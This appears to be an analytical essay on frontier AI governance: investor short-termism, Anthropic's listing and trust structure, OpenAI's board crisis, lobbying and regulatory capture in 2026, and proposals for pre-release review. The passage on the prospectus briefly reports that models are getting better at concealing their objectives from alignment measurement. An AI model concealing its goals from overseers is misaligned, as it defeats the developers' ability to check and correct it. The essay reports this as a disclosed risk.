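The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) how rational investors can push managers into short-termism. In his model, managers care about today's share price as well as the firm's long-run value. Investors cannot see everything that managers do, so they use current earnings to predict future ones. Managers can therefore raise the share price by boosting this year's earnings, even if doing so reduces later earnings by more.

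Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year if it carries out its safety tests, and investors value it at five times its lasting earnings. Skipping the tests adds $10 million to this year's earnings but costs $15 million later, in today's money. Investors see the earnings but not the tests. They value the firm as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | Investors expect testing | Investors expect skipping |
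|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 500 | 445 |
| Firm skips | 550 | 495 |

Investors who expect a firm to skip safety tests subtract $10 million from its reported earnings before valuing it, so a firm that runs the tests looks worse than it is. Whatever investors expect, skipping the tests adds $50 million to the firm's market value compared with running them. Investors soon learn to expect skipping and are not fooled by it, but the firm ends up worth $495 million instead of $500 million. A manager will still skip the tests if today's share price carries more than about 9% of the weight in the decision. If investors could see whether the firm ran the tests, the temptation to skip them would disappear, so shareholders have a reason to want independent safety audits.

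Many executives admit they would behave this way. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value, and 78% would give up some value to smooth earnings. These answers are hypothetical, and most of the executives had small sacrifices in mind. But safety research is tempting to cut, because it usually takes years for outsiders to notice its absence.

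In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested about 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed firms about 3.7%. Private firms also responded more strongly to new opportunities, and this difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model would predict. However, firms choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in ways that size and industry don't capture.

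### Doubts about the damage

The comparison of investment mostly concerns physical assets. In *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues used US tax returns and found that listed firms invested more than private ones, largely because they invested more in research and development. This result is more relevant to AI companies, because much of their work is research.

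Mark Roe of Harvard Law School doubts that short-termism does much damage to the economy as a whole. In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018), he looked for the effects it should have had. Corporate research spending had been rising, not falling. Physical investment had weakened, but it had also weakened in countries where stock markets put less pressure on managers. And some of the most valuable American companies, such as Amazon, were known for sacrificing current profit to grow.

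Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago used a similar test in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018). Critics had been saying for more than 35 years that companies were too focused on the short term. If they had been right at the start, the neglected investments should have lowered profits by then, but corporate profits were near record highs. Patient investors should also have made unusually large returns by funding what the stock market neglected, but Kaplan found little sign of this in venture capital.

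These are good reasons to doubt that stock markets have ruined corporate investment, but they are weaker evidence about safety. National totals can look healthy while individual firms skip precautions, and high profits may result from pushing costs onto other people. A firm that neglects protection against a rare disaster will look profitable every year until the disaster happens. The research supports the claim that some managers sacrifice some long-run value to please investors, but it does not show how much AI developers do so.

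### Investors who wait years for a profit

Investors in frontier AI seem very patient. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. It still raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. People who cared only about this year's profit would not have invested. An investor who discounts at 8% would need OpenAI to be worth about $1.8 trillion in five years to justify that valuation, and one who discounts at 30% would need it to be worth about $4.6 trillion.

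The pressure on developers may therefore come mostly from racing, and a race for a distant prize attracts patient investors. Suppose that leading the AI market in ten years will be worth $100 billion. That prize is worth $46 billion today to a patient investor who discounts future money at 8% a year, but only $7 billion to an impatient one who discounts it at 30%. A patient developer has more reason to spend heavily and release early if it thinks an early lead will last. So reforms that make investors more patient could make the race worse.

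Even when investors are patient about profit, a company still faces deadlines. OpenAI's $11 billion covers about three months of operating losses at the autumn rate, and the whole funding round, which may reach $20 billion, would cover less than six. OpenAI has other cash, but it must keep persuading investors to provide more. They can't observe its profits in 2035, so they judge it by this quarter's users, sales and models. A company that can lose billions for years can therefore still fear showing investors one disappointing product. This is Stein's problem again, except that the company has different numbers to inflate.

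Anthropic's third quarter shows how demanding those expectations are. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls "not good growth". Prediction markets lowered their estimate of the company's value by about 4% on the news. The newsletter attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of some Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Investors who value a company less because it has fallen behind may well be thinking about the distant future, but their reaction pressures the company to release a better model soon.

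Early backers and staff may also have shorter horizons than the company. A listing makes it easier for them to sell their stakes, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic filed to go public. Someone who plans to sell next year wants the price to be high then, even if buyers are paying for profits they expect in 2035.

Investors can also punish a listed company faster than a private one. When Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta would spend up to $72 billion on AI that year, the company's shares fell 11% in a day, according to Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter*. The fall shows that listed developers can't count on the patience investors have shown OpenAI. It doesn't prove that Meta's investors were short-sighted, since they may have correctly decided that the money would be wasted.

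### Anthropic sells shares

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. The company didn't urgently need cash. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus, which thezvi quotes.

The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that thezvi reproduces, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and most of them cannot be cancelled. If the payments were even, they would come to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with about $67 billion in revenue if the third quarter's figure is multiplied by four. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from usage, while many of its costs are fixed, and it warns that slow growth could leave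 it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A pause of a few weeks would not bankrupt such a company, because the money it held in June would cover at least two years of those payments with no revenue. But its contracts to buy this much computing mean it needs customers to keep using more of it, which limits how long it can disappoint them.

#### What its legal form allows

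Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

Delaware law doesn't rank these interests, and only shareholders can sue over how directors balance them. In a listed company, they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that loses money in an AI-assisted attack can't sue on these grounds. Courts defer to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest. The legal form therefore protects directors who give up profit for safety, but does little to make them do so.

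Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus mentions the "Company Purpose" 42 times and offers no assurance that Anthropic will achieve it.

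#### Who has the votes

The public can buy only one of Anthropic's five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how they divide money from control:

| Class | Holder | Share of the profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | Together, 49.9% on most matters |
| F | The seven founders, through a company | No | 50.1% on most matters |
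| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than founders | No | Limited matters only |

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are cast the way the public voted. The share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

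With this much control, the founders need not fear that impatient shareholders will replace them. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida found that shares in technology companies with more than one class of stock, which can give founders extra votes, beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Shares in those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Freedom from shareholder pressure may have helped the first group plan ahead. But founders with the most promising companies are also best placed to demand extra votes, so their shares might have done well anyway.

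Shareholders sometimes want more caution than founders do. If a founder has enough votes to resist impatient investors, a reckless founder can also use them to resist investors who are worried about risks. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists for years when they raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

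The founders still have reasons to care about the share price. Dario Amodei's Class A holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave Amodei about $4 billion at that price. A higher price would also raise more money for the causes they want to support, so the pledge reduces their personal stake more than it reduces their interest in the price. Stein's model applies to any manager who cares about the share price, including one with extra votes.

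#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders don't choose most of the board. That power belongs to the Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The process has several steps:

1. The trustees, who normally number five, choose their own successors.
2. They use the Class T share to elect and remove directors who together hold a majority of the board's seats.
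3. The board oversees the company and its chief executive.

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

In early October 2026, before the listing, the Trust did not hold the board majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

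A harder problem is that others can change the Trust. The lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had published too little for outsiders to judge the arrangement. The trust agreement was still secret in October 2026, according to loops. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

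If so, the Trust is a good defence against outside investors who want quick profits, because they can't easily gather enough votes, but a much weaker one against a mistake the founders and staff make together. thezvi also describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In late October its four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. People like these may be good at noticing when managers are deceiving themselves, but they would probably depend on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

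#### What the prospectus discloses

Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It also said it may become less able to measure its models' alignment, because the models have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

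Investors can't tell from these warnings how likely a disaster is. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave any out. Securities law also deals with losses to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

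Anthropic did disclose one risk that directly affects outsiders, warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If an incident caused $1 trillion of damage, all the money Anthropic held in June plus the proceeds of the listing would pay for about a fifth. Shareholders would probably lose most of their investment too, so they have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that people could trace to the company, but much less reason to prevent one that nobody could trace.

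#### What the listing can test

If stock markets make developers short-termist, we should now see Anthropic start to cut work that doesn't raise sales soon, especially before it reports its results. There is some precedent for a change after listing. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew. After listing, the companies' own inventors produced less influential patents, partly because skilled inventors left, although the companies also bought innovations from elsewhere.

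Any such effect would take years to appear. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above that price by December 4, which is better evidence of investors' moods than of safety spending. In the month of the listing, Anthropic postponed its next big training run by six weeks. That counts against the idea that it would do anything for a good first impression, but a delay that short matters little to investors who are paying for profits many years away.

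Anthropic's prospectus fits the racing explanation better than the short-horizon one, because more patient shareholders would still be funding a race. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI, and said it would adopt most of Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier only if the whole industry did. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

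### OpenAI's board and its limits

OpenAI once gave investors even less formal power. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Many also trusted Altman, and the board had given them little explanation, so money was probably only part of their motive.

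The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for OpenAI and concluded that a breakdown of trust caused it, not a dispute over product safety or the pace of development. Although people often describe the episode as a victory of profit over safety, it is better evidence that a board can have full legal authority and still lose to people it can't replace.

In October 2025 OpenAI also turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors, and Microsoft held 27% of the company. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this duty is stricter than the balancing that Delaware law requires of Anthropic's board.

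| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses most, and the founders dominate the vote on the rest | The Foundation chooses them all |
| Does the Trust or Foundation own a financial stake? | No | Yes, about 26% after the 2025 restructuring |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

The Foundation's stake in OpenAI pays for its charitable work, so the body that is supposed to restrain the company gets richer when the company's value rises. Anthropic's trustees don't have that conflict. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to list in 2027, which would also expose a company with much larger losses to public investors.

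Anthropic's trustees could face the same resistance as OpenAI's old board if they elected directors to stop a profitable release. The company has about 5,300 employees, many of whom could leave for a competitor. By late 2026, however, many employees at both companies were more worried about the companies' strongest models than about delays. Employees with enough influence to make a board keep a chief executive could also make a company hold back a model.

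## Capture and political short-termism: do commercial interests bend official judgement?

Companies racing to develop AI have good reason to influence the officials who could slow the race down. Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. A company can also change an official's mind with a good argument, which isn't capture. The worry is that officials will do what companies want even when the evidence doesn't support it.

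Commercial pressure can reach officials by four routes. Elections are a separate cause, because they can distort judgement even when no company is involved.

| Cause | How it can bend a decision |
|---|---|
| Lobbying and campaign money | Officials listen more to donors, or fear attack advertising |
| Officials drawn from industry or investment | They share the industry's outlook and may profit from their own decisions |
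| Dependence on companies for information | Officials see only the risks and benefits that companies show them |
| The government's own stake in growth and in leading China | Officials already want what the companies want |
| Elections | Officials discount whatever will happen after the next vote |

A route to influence gives companies only an opportunity to sway officials. Showing that they did so requires a decision that changed after they applied pressure, and some reason to think it would have been different without that pressure.

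### The order that Trump declined to sign

The best-documented case is an executive order that President Trump almost signed on May 21, 2026. The draft would have let the government examine the strongest models for up to 90 days before release, if their developers agreed. Some executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony when Trump cancelled it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

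David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned that morning. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that officials thought Sacks supported the order, but that the night before he had begun to worry the voluntary review might one day become mandatory. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that the call had changed Trump's mind, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The role of Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both spoke to Trump before the cancellation, but Musk and Meta say the conversations took place only afterwards. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

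Twelve days later, at the urging of Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump signed a weaker version that allowed up to 30 days of access. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry had asked for 14 days. The opponents won a short delay and a much shorter inspection, but they didn't stop the order. The text changed after they objected, which is good evidence of influence.

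This is weaker evidence that "the AI industry" captured the president, because the industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the vetting system. The opponents also had allies inside the government, including officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office, according to Semafor.

The industry split again that summer, when Google's Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body to set safety standards. Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang separately told Trump they objected, and he did not agree to the plan. Hindustan Times' sources say the three stalled it. In both cases, the outcome favoured the companies that wanted less oversight.

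### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the total from the companies' filings at only $5.79 million and attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These are small sums for such companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million was about one dollar for every $8,000 of its revenue that quarter.

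Political money may matter most for the access it brings. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often.

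AI executives have access to Trump. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have given $25 million to Trump's political causes, Huang has given money for the new White House ballroom, and chief executives call Trump directly. But Trump cancelled the signing of the May order even though OpenAI supported it, so a large donation doesn't guarantee the result a donor's company wants.

The most open attempt to influence Congress came from Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light federal regulation, and its backers include Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it copied a cryptocurrency group that had spent heavily against hostile candidates and for friendly ones. Its best-known target was Alex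 Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. The network spent $8 million to defeat him, and he lost his primary in June.

However, the other side spent more. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose donors include Dario Amodei, spent $15 million supporting Bores. Over the whole campaign it spent more than $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not use the money for elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigning. A campaigner for AI safety told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation. That is plainly wrong about these two groups, but closer to the truth about the biggest individual donors. Musk alone spent more than $445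 million on the elections, though he cares about many issues besides AI.

Election results don't show how much influence the money bought. By the first count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had mostly backed people in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

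Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Fear would be harder to detect, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid Bores's fate leaves no record. The campaign spending therefore shows a serious attempt at influence, but it doesn't show that any particular vote in Congress changed as a result.

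### Officials with investments in AI

Trump's first two White House advisers on AI, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists. Sacks sold some holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). White House ethics waivers allowed him to keep these investments.

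Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks's "sham ethics waivers" let him profit from the job. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. Hindustan Times reports that some administration officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

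Sacks clearly had influence. He helped shape a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm had lobbied for this. Two months after leaving his post, he was still able to help stop the May order. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council has continued to push a similar policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

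It is much harder to show that Sacks's investments caused his opinions. Someone who believes that AI will do great good and that regulation will get in the way is likely to invest in AI and to advise against regulating it. Steve Bannon, who once worked for Trump and opposes Sacks on AI, said he was more troubled by Sacks's judgement than by the conflicts of interest. If Sacks had sold all his investments, he would have removed the suspicion that they influenced his advice, but he would probably have kept the same opinions.

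### Interference at the testing centre

Collin Burns's removal in April, four days after he became director of the US testing centre, is evidence of an unusual kind of political interference. The White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

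The administration was not applying a consistent rule about conflicts of interest. An agency might reasonably refuse to let a developer's former employee judge that developer's models, but this administration had let investors with AI holdings shape its whole policy. The removal also did not serve the industry as a whole, since it deprived the centre of a director with rare technical skills and mainly hurt a company that officials disliked.

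The evidence about the centre's informal reporting line to the White House is weaker. It comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). No example is known of the White House altering findings to please the industry, so for now the arrangement shows only that it has an opportunity to do so. But the centre had already stopped publishing its assessments, so any such change would be hard to discover.

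Not all politicians want a weaker centre. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to defend its research, arguing that more of it would help American developers compete.

### Learning about AI from the people who sell it

Hindustan Times reports that some White House aides have had to learn about AI on the job and have asked people in the industry how it works. Officials also hold regular calls with Sam Altman and with Anthropic's executives. None of this is improper, but people who learn a subject from a company may also pick up its view of which risks are serious. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama warns in Persuasion that governments short of expertise tend to hand the work to private companies, and that this could easily lead to capture in AI.

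Disagreement among rival companies limits this danger, because an official who talks to several of them will hear conflicting accounts. Some administration officials have complained to executives that the industry's divisions make it hard to agree on a policy.

The government also has its own experts. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had reported that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Experts later qualified this account, but Fukuyama credits national security officials with turning Washington towards intervention. However, these officials know much more about hacking than about whether a model might deceive its developer, so the government probably depends more on companies to judge the risk of deception.

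### Growth and the race with China

Trump has said that he puts American leadership first. After cancelling the May signing, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead". He also defends data centres as good for the economy. His statements are strong evidence that these aims affected the decision.

They are not evidence of capture. A president may sincerely believe that falling behind China is the greater danger, and weighing such dangers is part of the job. But this motive distorts judgement if officials stop asking how much a precaution would reduce the lead. A voluntary 30-day inspection delays each model by at most a month, and by less if testing overlaps with work the developer would do anyway.

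Companies encourage this way of thinking. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen's firm all argued that differing state laws could give China an edge, and Sacks made a similar argument against the May order. This makes it hard to separate the government's own aims from the industry's lobbying.

Fear of China can also favour stricter rules. In July the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models that anyone can download. Sacks, an adviser who favours light regulation, objected that rules should address security risks and not shield American companies from foreign competition, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

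### The next election

Even officials free of company influence may neglect distant risks. Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion now and prevents $50 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the next ten years. The precaution is worth having, but an official who counts only the benefits that arrive before an election in two years sees $10 billion of benefit and rejects it.

Voters can encourage short-termism. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians may get just as little credit for preventing an AI disaster.

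In 2026, however, electoral pressure mostly favoured more caution. Trump's outside advisers warned that his support for data centres could make him seem out of touch, but he kept supporting them. If he had been trying only to please voters, he would probably have moved towards stricter rules. The sources who explained the May cancellation to reporters cited regulation and China, not the midterms.

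The economy is a more plausible link to elections. In late 2025 Sacks wrote that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession". Any government that hopes to be re-elected has a reason to avoid a recession before the vote, even if slower investment would be safer in the long run. This gives officials a motive to reject safety rules, but none of those involved is known to have done so for this reason.

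### Each side accuses the other of capture

Critics of light rules say that the industry wrote them. The changes to the May order and the order against state laws support a weak version of this claim. But companies didn't get everything they paid for. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late June, after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, AI executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

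Opponents of strict rules make the reverse accusation, that AI companies support regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Vice President JD Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt Anthropic's competitors. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk objected to the industry-funded body partly because it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

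Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline developers. He says the leading companies should slow down if they think it necessary, without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But the economic models of racing suggest that a company might prefer a common rule to slowing down alone, because the rule would slow its rivals too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote one of those models, told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may therefore support regulation for reasons other than public-minded restraint. A company can ask for rules out of self-interest without trying to keep competitors out of the market.

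Whether a rule is good doesn't depend on why people support it. Suppose a compulsory test costs each of six developers $20 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm to outsiders. The rule is worth having even if companies supported it only for profit. But if the cost also drives out a smaller rival, and the weaker competition does $400 million of harm, the rule is a mistake even if its supporters were sincere.

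Motives are still useful for deciding what to check. If leading developers support a rule, officials should ask whether smaller firms can afford to comply and who will choose the regulator's members. California's law partly addresses the concern about smaller firms by putting its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Opponents have interests too. Nvidia could lose chip sales if AI companies slow down, but its worry about who would run the new body may still be justified.

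### Can voters or courts correct the distortion?

Federal AI policy is far from what Americans tell pollsters they want. In polls cited by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who favours slowing AI development, 67% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Four in five wanted the government to keep safety rules even if they slowed development, as did almost 80% of Republicans. The federal government still relies on voluntary testing, and in September Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

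The gap doesn't prove capture, and the public may be wrong about how fast AI should develop. Voters also object to AI for many reasons. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, but people who dislike a data centre nearby may have no opinion about how to test a frontier model.

Voters punished politicians close to the industry in the November elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a group linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. A Republican lobbyist told them that the party's "beat China" message had not resonated with voters. But elections are an imprecise way to correct AI policy, because people vote on many issues at once. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice,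 though Wiblin doesn't count AI among the top three issues.

Even a clear message from voters has to get through Congress. Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If all of them supported a safety bill, they would need this many Republicans as well:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
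| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 40 |

These rules favour whoever wants to block a law. Leading the Future doesn't need a majority in Congress, because 41 senators or one president can be enough to stop a bill. The new Congress can still do some things without Trump's agreement. It can make company executives and officials testify under oath, which could reveal why the testing centre stopped publishing. It can also attach money for the centre to budget bills that a president is reluctant to veto.

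Courts can do less to correct official judgement that commercial interests have distorted. They can strike down an order that exceeds an official's powers, but when a president declines to sign an order, a judge usually has nothing to review. The December 2025 order also provides for court challenges to state safety laws, so litigation may remove rules as well as enforce them.

Product liability, which Sacks prefers, would let courts correct developers' incentives instead. The European Union's stricter liability rules start to apply on December 9, 2026. But liability fails when victims can't trace the harm or the developer can't pay for it.

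## Institutional designs and the failure each one addresses

Proposals for governing frontier AI fall roughly into two groups. Some would have outsiders examine the models, which helps if officials lack information or developers judge their own products too favorably. Others would change what a developer gains or loses by taking a risk, which helps if the developer knows the danger but has reason to go ahead anyway.

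The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they support outside testing before release and a body that can limit access to the most dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic would base this body on an aviation regulator, while Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers one like the organization that polices American stockbrokers.

### A government agency that can block a release

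An aircraft maker can't deliver a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a similar system for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the proposal would require testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block models that failed. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

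In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which asked for less than the company had in public. The bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws. At the end of November, Amodei again called for regulators who could block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

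Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that comes close to the aviation model. As MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, the developer of the imagined flaw-finding model would have to give the National Security Agency the model, its safety tests and its release plans. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take another 30. If the agency recommended a stronger safeguard, the developer would generally have to add it before release. A developer that disagreed could probably sue, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and the agency's reasons might be secret.

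Under Gottheimer's rule, the developer could release the model if the agency missed its deadline. In aviation, by contrast, an unfinished review keeps the plane on the ground. The rule stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also means an overworked agency would let dangerous models through. Six developers each submitting six new or heavily modified models a year would give the NSA about three reviews at a time if each took 30 days, and about six if each took 60.

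Other bills seek the same power in different ways. S.2938, introduced in the U.S. Senate, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on developers, and override state AI laws.

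#### What happened with the 737 MAX

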